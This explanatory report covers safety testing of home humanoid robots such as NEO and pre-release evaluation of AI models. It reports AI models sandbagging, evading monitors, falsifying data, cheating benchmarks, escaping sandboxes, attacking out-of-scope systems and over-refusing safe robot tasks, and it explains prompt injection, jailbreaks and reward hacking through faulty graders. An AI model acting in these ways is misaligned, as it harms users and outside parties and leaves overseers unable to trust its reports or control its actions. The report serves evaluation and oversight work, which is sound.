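Here $v$ is the impact speed, $m_R$ is the moving mass of the robot, $m_H$ is the mass of the body part, and $k$ is the stiffness of whatever lies between them. Suppose $\mu$ is 2 kg and the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second. With a hard shell ($k$ = 50,000 newtons per metre), the peak force is about 160 newtons. With a soft cover a tenth as stiff, it is 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg. Halving the speed halves the force, whereas halving $\mu$ reduces it by only 29%.

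1X designed NEO around these quantities. The Robot Report reports 1X's claims that the robot weighs 29.9 kg and is covered from head to toe in a soft polymer lattice. 1X also claims that NEO's motors move the joints through tendons, which produce the low-energy movements a home needs, and that the joints are pinch-proof.

The repair website iFixit lists NEO's hand speed as 8 metres per second, although Merritt wrote that the robot moves slowly. In the example above, a hand at that speed would hit with 800 newtons even through the soft cover, and the cover would have to compress by 16 centimetres, which is more than any robot's padding allows. A speed limit is therefore essential, and the motor electronics should enforce it, because a policy that only tends to move slowly could still swing the arm fast in an unfamiliar situation.

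To measure contact, testers drive the arm into a force sensor mounted behind a spring and padding that imitate a particular body part. They repeat this at different speeds, with the arm bent and outstretched, and with and without a load. For blows to the head, they put an accelerometer in a dummy's head and calculate the head injury criterion:

$$\text{HIC} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\left[(t_2 - t_1)\left(\frac{1}{t_2 - t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right)^{2.5}\right]$$

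The acceleration $a$ is in multiples of gravity, and the formula uses the interval of the impact that gives the highest value. The power of 2.5 makes a short, violent blow count for more than a long, mild one. A constant acceleration of 49 times gravity for 15 milliseconds gives a value of about 250, and iFixit lists NEO's value as below 250. That figure means little unless the reader knows which test produced it, because a slow arm touching an adult's head and the whole robot falling on a child would give very different results.

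Pinching depends less on speed, because the motor keeps pushing after the finger is trapped. According to iFixit, NEO's arm can carry about 8 kg, so it must be able to push upwards with at least 80 newtons. A maker can't set a force limit far below that without reducing the payload. The maker could allow high forces only when the hand holds something heavy, but then testers must check that the robot can distinguish a heavy dish from a trapped finger. They should also check whether the finger can be freed after the robot stops, because a brake that locks the joint would keep it trapped.

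Force limits give almost no protection against knives. A push of 50 newtons spread over ten square centimetres of padding is harmless to most people, but the same push through a square millimetre of steel exerts a thousand times the pressure. 1X's stated restriction on sharp objects would address this hazard by design. To test the restriction, testers have to hide a knife among spoons and see whether the robot picks it up.

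The battery is a separate hazard. iFixit gives NEO's battery capacity as 842 watt-hours. In abuse tests, engineers overcharge, short-circuit, heat, crush and puncture batteries, then check for fire or explosion. A home robot can also fall over, so its maker should drop the whole robot and then charge it, in case the fall damaged a cell. NEO plugs itself in, so a charging fault might occur while the family is asleep.

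### Falling over, and why cutting the power can make it worse

NEO sometimes falls, as Merritt reported. If it tipped over like a rigid pole 1.68 metres long, the top would hit the floor at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} \approx 7 \text{ metres per second}$$

The fall would release about 250 joules, as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from 2.5 metres. A 60 kg robot of the same height would land at the same speed with twice the energy.

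However, a light robot is easier to knock over. To stay upright after a push, a robot has to put a foot roughly

$$d = v\sqrt{h/g}$$

ahead of it, where $v$ is the speed the push gives its centre of mass and $h$ is the height of that centre. Suppose a 12 kg toddler runs into a 30 kg robot at 1.25 metres per second and stops dead. The robot moves off at 0.5 metres per second and, with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres, has to step about 15 centimetres. A 60 kg robot would need only half that step.

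Testers can push a walking robot with a swinging weight, from every direction and at every stage of its stride. They should do this in a furnished kitchen, because a robot that always recovers on a clear floor may fall when an open dishwasher door blocks the spot where it needs to step.

An emergency stop usually makes a stationary industrial robot arm safe by cutting its power. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that cutting the power to a humanoid's motors makes it fall, which may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. If a child is crawling under the robot, pressing the emergency button could make it fall on the child, the worst accident in the table.

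A balancing robot therefore needs a controlled stop, in which it puts down its load and kneels or sits before turning off its motors. This takes time and space. According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, users of its four-legged robot should allow up to about a metre for a safety stop on flat ground, and more on slopes.

The load also affects how the robot should stop. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a fixed robot arm carrying water. When the controller did not account for the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for it, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the tilt was only 5.3 degrees. This was one trajectory, but it illustrates the choice a robot faces if a child runs in front of it while it is carrying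 hot liquid. A quick stop could scald the child, and a gentler stop avoids a collision only if it begins early enough.

A kitchen is too small to avoid the problem by keeping people at a distance. POSITRON, a vendor, proposes adding the area a falling humanoid could hit to the usual safety distance, which adds about 1.7 metres for a robot of NEO's height. If stopping took one second and one metre, and the toddler covered another 1.25 metres in that time, the robot would have to start stopping when she was almost four metres away. Tech Briefs reports a more basic objection, that a rule against touching would make a humanoid useless because its value comes from touching things.

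Engineers should test a controlled stop by triggering it at random moments, including mid-step and while the robot is carrying a full pan. By the rule of three, 300 stops without a fall or a spill would support the claim that fewer than 1% go wrong. They should start some stops with a low battery or a failed joint, because a robot can't kneel without power.

### Separating safety functions from the policy

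Engineers keep safety functions, such as a force limit in the motor electronics, separate from the learned policy so that test results for those functions remain valid after the policy changes. This works only if the policy can't bypass the limit, which Tsai and colleagues explicitly assume in their argument.

Google DeepMind's documents show why a learned model is a poor substitute for a safety-rated system. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a reasoning model that can detect people nearby and bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* calls the models' feature for stopping near people "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical use, including any use where a malfunction could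 foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which seems to cover a robot working in a kitchen near a toddler.

In humanoids, the separation between learned control and safety functions is also incomplete. A humanoid has to keep its balance to stop safely, and both Figure and 1X use learned controllers for balance. A learned controller that keeps the robot from falling on a child performs a safety function, even if the maker doesn't call it one. The maker could write a simple, separate controller just for kneeling, or put the robot on a wide, wheeled base that stays upright without power. Otherwise, the maker has to hold the learned controller to the same standard of evidence as the force limit.

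Even a perfect separation would not prevent some hazards. Suppose a grandmother asks the robot for her evening tablets and it hands her someone else's. The arm moves slowly, touches nobody and stays far below every force limit. Force sensors and speed limits cannot catch the error, because the danger depends on what the object is and who receives it.

Tsai and colleagues also describe a lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. A robot that moves the lamp without touching the pitcher can still pull the pitcher off the table. They suggest testing the same request twice, changing only the route of the cord. If the robot behaves identically both times, it probably hasn't detected the cord.

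Other hazards depend on what happened earlier. In another of their examples, a robot wipes up paint, someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth, and it is later asked to wipe a pale chair. The cloth may still hold paint, so the robot should not rely on a task record that lists it as clean. Testers can stage this with washable paint and measure how much ends up on the chair's fabric. The same test would suit a chopping board that has held raw chicken.

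Researchers have built filters that translate the meaning of a scene into limits on a robot's movement. One of them, CORE, uses camera images to draw boundaries around dangerous areas. Tsai and colleagues report that in 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures occurred because CORE misunderstood the situation or put the boundary in the wrong place, not because it failed to enforce a correct boundary. Conventional safety engineering is good at enforcement, but better motor electronics would not have prevented these failures.

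### Can the model recognise a dangerous instruction?

A tester can begin without a robot, by describing a situation and asking whether an instruction is acceptable. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, did this on a large scale with ASIMOV, a set of tests from Google DeepMind. They use "semantic safety" to mean the many common-sense rules that nobody can list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

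The questions came from two main sources. One was images from everyday robot and human tasks, to which an image generator added a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot. The other was injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. The evaluation set contains 2,273 instructions, and people judged 1,140 of the items. The score is the share of cases in which the model agrees with those people about whether an instruction is undesirable.

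Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model of the time, agreed with them in 83.6% of cases. Sermanet and colleagues then gave the model written rules of behaviour, called "constitutions", and agreement rose to 87.7% with the best overall set. They also ran an adversarial version in which the prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey any constitution. In that version, adding a constitution raised agreement from 33.6% to 80.9%. The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two results with a constitution. The average without one is 58.6%.

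The best constitution improved the results, but it is about 300,000 characters long and would slow down every decision. Rules can also make a robot too cautious. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation because its constitution protected fragile items.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the benchmark with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a physical limit. The best models from three companies identified the most likely injury in a written scenario about 92% of the time. They were worse at judging how an action would affect the risk of that injury, scoring at most 74%. GPT-5 was 40% less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text.

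The models were also inaccurate at identifying the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and an arm moving at half a metre per second covers almost 40 centimetres in that time. The smaller, faster models that would suit a robot's own computer generally did worse.

In the image test, the model was given a limit, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and had to point to the objects it could safely handle. Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 similar examples, partly with reinforcement learning that penalised violations, and it broke the limit less often than any of the major models. Because they made the training examples with the same procedure as the test, the improvement may be smaller with real objects.

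In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic. Parada explains that it measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This is closer to what a home robot has to do than answering multiple-choice questions.

Home robots should be tested for discrimination as well as injury. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2025) tested language models for discrimination in tasks such as deciding how close a robot should come to a person, rescuing people and helping at home, and also assessed the models' safety in context. A maker can run a similar test by repeating a request and changing only the description of the person. If the robot then keeps farther away or offers less help, the difference comes from the description.

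### Can the robot act on what it recognises?

A correct answer doesn't guarantee a safe movement, so researchers have started to test robots on the whole task. But a clumsy robot can look safe in these tests because it fails at the dangerous action, such as picking up the wrong tablets to hand to someone. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with pairs of scenes that have the same layout and need the same movement, but only one scene is dangerous. A robot that completes the safe task and refuses the dangerous one has recognised the difference.

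Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, tested current general-purpose models as the controllers of robot arms. Their test set, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a physical arm, in five groups:

- The request itself is dangerous, such as putting a phone in water.
- The request is harmless, but the obvious route is not, such as carrying a cup over a laptop.
- Something changes during the task, such as a cat jumping into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell.
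- Writing in the scene tries to give the robot a different, harmful instruction.
- Safety depends on something from earlier, such as an allergy.

A run counts as harmful if it causes harm or creates a clear danger of it, for example by moving a knife above someone's hand. Zhu and colleagues also built a protective layer, LEASH, in which a second model uses the camera images to approve or reject the task, each action, and each gripper opening or pour. The table shows the results with and without LEASH.

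| Model | Harmful simulated runs | Harmful physical runs, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 5 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 3 → 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 2 → 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | 10 → 5 |

The test tasks are deliberately hazardous, so ordinary chores would cause less harm. But strong models still make basic mistakes. In one simulated run, Gemini 4 Argon put several pills in a cup although the user could take only one.

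The simulated results for GPT-6 Astra are good evidence that LEASH helps, because 276 runs produced 31 harmful outcomes without it and none with it. The physical results are much weaker evidence. The absence of harm in 13 physical runs with LEASH is compatible with a true harm rate as high as about 21%. Both of Astra's harmful physical runs happened without LEASH, but this would happen about a quarter of the time even if LEASH had no effect.

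Unlike a force limit, LEASH depends on a second model that is itself a learned system and can misread the scene. Sermanet and colleagues had proposed an independent "safety brain" of this kind without building it. In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built another such monitor for household robots and found that current models' ability to detect unsafe actions remained a bottleneck. A maker that relies on such a monitor has to test it like any other policy, including for mistakes it shares with the model it supervises.

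The tasks with misleading writing overlap with security testing. Security testers also check whether an outsider could take control of the robot or send it false commands, and privacy testers check what its cameras record and who can see the recordings. Both matter for NEO because remote operators sometimes use its body and cameras. According to Merritt, NEO did not do any of the tasks autonomously in a Wall Street Journal reporter's test. That test is independent evidence about NEO's abilities, but it doesn't show whether the robot would refuse a dangerous request by itself.

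Refusing too many safe tasks is also a failure. One commercial robot-control service in RoboRisk caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but completed the task safely in only 28% of them. After the user mentioned a peanut allergy, it refused to put down a plate when doing so was safe. On the physical arm, the four stronger models never managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or pass someone a small knife, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks in simulation. Zhu and colleagues call this the "Human-Presence Gap". Simulation results can therefore be misleading about a robot's caution as well as its recklessness.

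Testers should record how a refusal ends. A robot that refuses to carry a pan of hot water past a child passes if it puts the pan on the counter, but fails if it freezes beside the child still holding the pan.

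## How are general-purpose AI models tested before release, and what do the tests miss?

Developers normally test a general-purpose AI model as a standalone product before anyone uses it to control a robot arm. They report the results in a system card, which describes the model's abilities, its failures in testing and its safeguards. Two examples from September 2026 are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes as one model with two levels of safeguards.

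### Testing for dangerous abilities

Developers measure what a model could do if misused and compare the results with thresholds. Crossing a threshold usually calls for stronger safeguards rather than cancelling the release. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons (its CB-1 level) but not novel ones (CB-2), and released it with expanded biological safeguards. OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI limited access to the most powerful of these capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

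Some tests measure how much the model helps people. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a test that gave participants 16 hours to complete a scientific task with Mythos 5.2. In a task about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic kept the model below CB-2.

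thezvi agrees with this decision but wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold. Without such a number, readers can't tell what result would have changed Anthropic's mind, and the company can explain away each small increase.

A threshold can also fall within a measurement's margin of error. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of its own AI development. The company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 came closer. thezvi cites an estimated speed-up of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. METR, an American non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, had put the figure at about 1.9 for another internal model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, but thezvi objects that the evidence can't rule out that it did.

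The interval includes values below and above 2, so both positions are compatible with the results. Anthropic can't show that the speed-up is below 2, and its critics can't show that it is above. The conclusion therefore depends on which side has to prove its case, and a developer should decide that before it sees the results. The day after the release, Anthropic updated a filing for investors to say that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models.

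Capability tests are also reliable only if the model does its best. OpenAI found that when testers told Astra to underperform on purpose (known as sandbagging), it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, although the finding doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

### Testing how the model behaves

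Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developer and users intend, particularly when breaking a rule would help it finish a task. Anthropic's main test is an automated audit that puts the model in simulated situations. The audit for Opus 5.5 used roughly 2,000, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model so far. The company had also widened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents.

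OpenAI compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how often each one failed four of the tests.

| Situation | Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has blocked a command | Tries it again or gets around the block | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access error appears | Looks for another way past it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise has an easier, forbidden target nearby | Attacks the forbidden target | 55.4% | 0% |
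| Office work with ambiguous instructions, under the default policy for asking permission | Causes an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The forbidden target is a honeypot, bait that testers plant to see whether the model takes it. OpenAI chose the hardest exercises it could find, and Astra solved only 1.3% of them legitimately. Testers of RL policies usually discard impossible cases, but they are useful here because the oracle checks what the model does when it can't succeed.

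OpenAI built the tests that use blocked commands and warnings after Astra's training had finished, so the model can't have memorised them. Its training did penalise cheating in other tasks, and the honeypot tested whether the effect of that training carried over to a new situation. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI notes that the test involved only two planted services.

OpenAI estimated how often a model misbehaves in ordinary work by using 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each task's earlier conversation and had the new model produce the next turn, while another language model simulated the responses of files and programs. An automated monitor rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 meant that a user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

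Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73. Neither received any at level 4. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. At Astra's rate of about one flag per 1,600 tasks, a company that ran a million similar tasks would get roughly 630 serious flags.

The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI had a model guess which of two trajectories was the original, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. However, the simulation replaces only the last turn, so it can't show mistakes that build up over a whole session with the new model. The monitor also relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of misconduct than Sol's, so flags may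 have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misconduct.

### Red teaming

In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers. They may try a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get harmful help from a model that would normally refuse. They may also try prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else.

The test set affects the comparison between models. OpenAI's earlier models did worse than Astra on a set of jailbreak prompts because attacking programs had designed the prompts to defeat those earlier models. OpenAI partly corrected for this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

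An attacker can also try many times, so even a small failure rate can make an eventual success likely. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 98% against Sol and 19% against Astra. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance against Astra would rise to 88%. Real attempts are not independent, because some attacks almost never work and others work repeatedly. In a harder test by the security company Gray Swan, with 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

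Developers often run these tests without their production filters to measure the model's own resistance to misuse. Without filters, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless security work, and with work that could serve either attack or defence, more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, and it refused malicious requests least often. The filters have to make up for this, but they can also block requests unnecessarily. In early testing, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, and Anthropic considers them equally robust.

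### What outside evaluators add

Developers choose their own tests and have a commercial interest in the results, so many also invite outside evaluators. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. METR worked without pay and examined the model's effect on AI research, not its alignment. It drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and approved the final version.

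The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises that appeared to leave an internet connection open by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code into software that other people use. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.3%.

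These results cast doubt on OpenAI's honeypot test as proof that Astra respects boundaries. The model never attacked the honeypot, but it went out of bounds in 12% of the institute's runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. It often asked for permission, and sometimes carried on after receiving only an automated reply. The institute, an independent tester, used a slightly different scenario and found a serious weakness that OpenAI's test had not revealed.

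Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to evaluate Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. That would be a large improvement, but Astra frequently wrote that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short evaluation period, Apollo concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

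### The answer key can be wrong

SWE-bench Verified was long a standard test of programming ability. A model receives a real bug report from an open-source project and writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that could reject a correct fix, which means at least 16% of the full set of 500 problems were flawed. OpenAI also found that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, were broken.

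Suppose no honest solution can pass the broken 30% of tasks. A model that scores 63% would then have solved 90% of the sound tasks, and a model that scores above 70% must have passed some broken tasks without an honest solution. Auditors should therefore examine surprising passes as well as failures.

Open-ended answers have no automatic test, so developers use lists of criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench awards points for the medically useful things that an answer contains, which favours long answers. In the professional version, OpenAI therefore adjusts the score for length:

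$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - 1.47 \times \frac{\text{length} - 2000}{500}$$

where length is the number of characters. Astra scored 68.2 with answers averaging 3,185 characters, which gives 64.7 after the adjustment. GPT-5.5 scored 57.2 with longer answers and fell to about 51.8. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but a patient with a complicated illness may need the longer answer.

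Developers can also make mistakes when they run a test. OpenAI published its card for Astra on 3 September and corrected the HealthBench results on 22 September because it had configured the evaluation wrongly. Customers had been using the model for almost three weeks by then. This mistake affected a health benchmark, but the same kind of mistake could affect a test that a developer uses to decide whether to release a model.

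### The model can cheat

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 it gave figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits it for work it didn't do. The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, so the scoring of cheating affects the result more here than most differences between models do.

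Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a different kind of cheating. In some runs of BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A model may also accidentally find answers that researchers have quoted in papers or blog posts. A developer that looked only at the score would overestimate the model's research ability.

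Some testers now measure cheating directly. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer. Most could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of all the tasks, or about 56, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

### How a faulty grader teaches a model to cheat

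Reinforcement learning trains a language model in environments, each with a task, tools the model can use and a grader that assigns the reward. A grading error does more damage during training than in a final test, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the reward.

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a developer repeatedly collects the model's attempts, keeps those that the grader accepts and trains the model to imitate them. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that cheat, $h$ the probability that the grader accepts a cheating attempt, and $s$ the probability that an honest attempt succeeds. After one round, the share of cheating becomes

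$$q' = \frac{qh}{qh + (1-q)s}$$

A hard programming task might have $s = 0.05$, and $h = 0.9$ because a program that quits before the tests begin usually counts as passing. If 1% of attempts use this trick at first, about 15% will after one round, 77% after two and 98% after three.

If the developer repairs the grader so that it accepts only 9% of cheating attempts, cheating still comes to dominate, making up more than half of the attempts after eight rounds. Cheating declines only if the grader accepts it less often than honest attempts succeed. Hard tasks therefore need much stricter graders than easy ones, and in an impossible task, where $s = 0$, any weakness in the grader trains the model to cheat.

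Real training is more complicated, but the calculation suggests what quality control should cover. Before training, a developer can check that the grader passes a correct solution and fails an empty one. The developer can also submit known tricks and count how many the grader catches, much as mutation testing counts how many planted faults a test suite catches. The grader should run where the model can't change the grader's files. During training, the developer can compare the reward with the score from a second grader that is never used to train the model. If the reward rises and the second score doesn't, someone should read the attempts that the first grader passed.

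OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training. It also tracks how often a model's chain of thought discusses being graded, rewarded or monitored. This increased slightly as Astra's training progressed, by amounts that varied across datasets. Developers can use such an increase to decide which environments to inspect first, although a model that thinks about the grader isn't necessarily cheating.

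### The model can recognise the test

Training can also make a model more aware of being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental reinforcement learning run. Newer models show these signs more often. At high reasoning effort, 41.1% of samples in Apollo's tests of Astra mentioned being evaluated, and at maximum effort, 50.6% did.

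In OpenAI's simulation of Codex tasks, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement.

If a fraction $a$ of test runs involve awareness, the overall rate of misconduct is

$$r = a\,r_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{unaware}}$$

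If the model recognises that it is being tested in half of the runs and always behaves well in them, the rate in the other half is twice the overall rate, a modest correction from 0.17% to 0.34%. But if it recognises mainly the scenarios that offer a strong temptation, the remaining runs contain few opportunities to misbehave and provide very little evidence about how an unsupervised model with access to a real bank account would behave.

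Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. Astra often considered whether the UK institute's hacking exercise was a simulation, and sometimes noticed real inaccuracies in it. It may have attacked outside targets because it believed they were fake. The institute is still investigating this, but warns against treating such a belief as an excuse. In earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

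The latest Claude models show more evaluation awareness (suspicion that they are being tested) than their predecessors. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic test in which an investigator examines a model's internal activity and a judge then scores how far this awareness affected the model's choices. The judge gave high scores to 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

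This is a reasonable demand, and a developer could partly meet it by running the same scenarios with and without clues that they are tests and comparing the results. OpenAI comes close in one respect. It uses a monitor to find runs in which good behaviour seemed to follow from reasoning about oversight, but it acknowledges that this doesn't prove the reasoning caused the behaviour.

Monitors of this kind depend on what the model writes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and can sometimes evade monitors when testers ask it to. Anthropic's examination of internal activity could reveal that a model suspects it is being tested even if it never says so, but researchers could misread that activity and wrongly conclude that the model suspects nothing.

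### The tests run out

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests for this reason, and Astra scored 99.99% on another. Developers can still use a saturated safety test to catch a new version that has become worse. Saturation is more of a problem in tests of dangerous abilities, because developers can no longer use a low score to rule the danger out.

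By February 2026, saturated tests were already affecting release decisions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reported that the model had saturated Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and that the company had surveyed its own employees to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. In July, in *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi described the autonomy tests as fully saturated and saw no sign that Anthropic was replacing them.

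Employees who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses, so it is worth surveying them. But they work for the company that wants to release the model, and outsiders can't easily repeat the survey.

Longer tests take a lot of work to build. A time horizon of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, and few test tasks are that long. Someone has to work through such a task for weeks to measure how long it takes a person, and then someone else has to check that the grader accepts good solutions. If the task leaks onto the internet, much of that work is wasted.

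Evaluators therefore increasingly rely on what developers tell them. In its report on Mythos 5.2, METR cited the model's results on Anthropic's internal benchmark of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. These tasks probably match the model's abilities better than most public ones do, but outsiders can't check them for the kinds of errors that OpenAI found in SWE-bench.

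### When a test reaches the outside world

In 2026, AI agents broke into real outside systems during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. The best-known case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI agents that were working on difficult hacking exercises. The honeypot test for Astra uses exercises from the same collection.

These incidents mean that the test set-up needs checking too. If an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of escaping in each run, an evaluation with 10,000 runs has almost a 10% chance of at least one escape before release. Similarly, someone testing a robot behind a fence has to check the fence before turning on the robot.

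OpenAI responded by isolating its models more strictly and encrypting the files that contain them. It now monitors all tool use by Astra models, including during training and evaluation, and alerts people who can stop the work. A new model must also pass alignment tests before employees can use it, and then goes through a period of restricted use. OpenAI paused work that did not meet the new requirements. These changes make sense because a model that can attack other systems is already dangerous inside the company, so testing it just before public release is too late.

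Anthropic's assessment of its models also became less favourable. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cited the company's verdict that an earlier model, Fable 5, posed "very low alignment risk". By September, after Anthropic had disclosed its own incidents, the card for Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Neither rating gives a probability, so readers can't tell how much Anthropic's confidence fell.

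Stricter isolation can make a test less informative. The UK institute used other language models to simulate every outside system, so nothing Astra did could cause real harm. But simulated systems contain mistakes that may reveal the simulation to a capable model. Connecting the model to real systems would remove those mistakes but allow real damage. A compromise is to build working copies of the outside systems on a network with no internet connection, which takes more work but leaves fewer mistakes.

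### When testing stops a release

Despite these weaknesses, release tests do seem to influence companies' release decisions. The strongest evidence concerns GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing. Both decisions delayed products that OpenAI had good commercial reasons to sell.

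Tests can be worth running even if they miss many unsafe models. Suppose that one model in ten is unsafe to release, and that the tests catch 60% of unsafe models and never reject a safe one. About 4% of the models that pass would then be unsafe, which is less than half the original 10%.

The 60% is an assumed figure for the share of faults that testing catches before release. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and the companies may not know it either. It is above zero, since one model was shelved. To estimate it, a laboratory could deliberately train models with hidden faults, give them to evaluators who don't know what the faults are, and measure the share they find.

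## Who decides that a system is ready, and on what argument?

The company that builds an AI model or a robot usually decides when to release it. Test results alone can't settle the decision, because someone has to judge whether the tests covered the right situations and how much risk is acceptable. In a safety case, the developer writes this judgement down so that others can check it for mistakes.

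### How a safety case works

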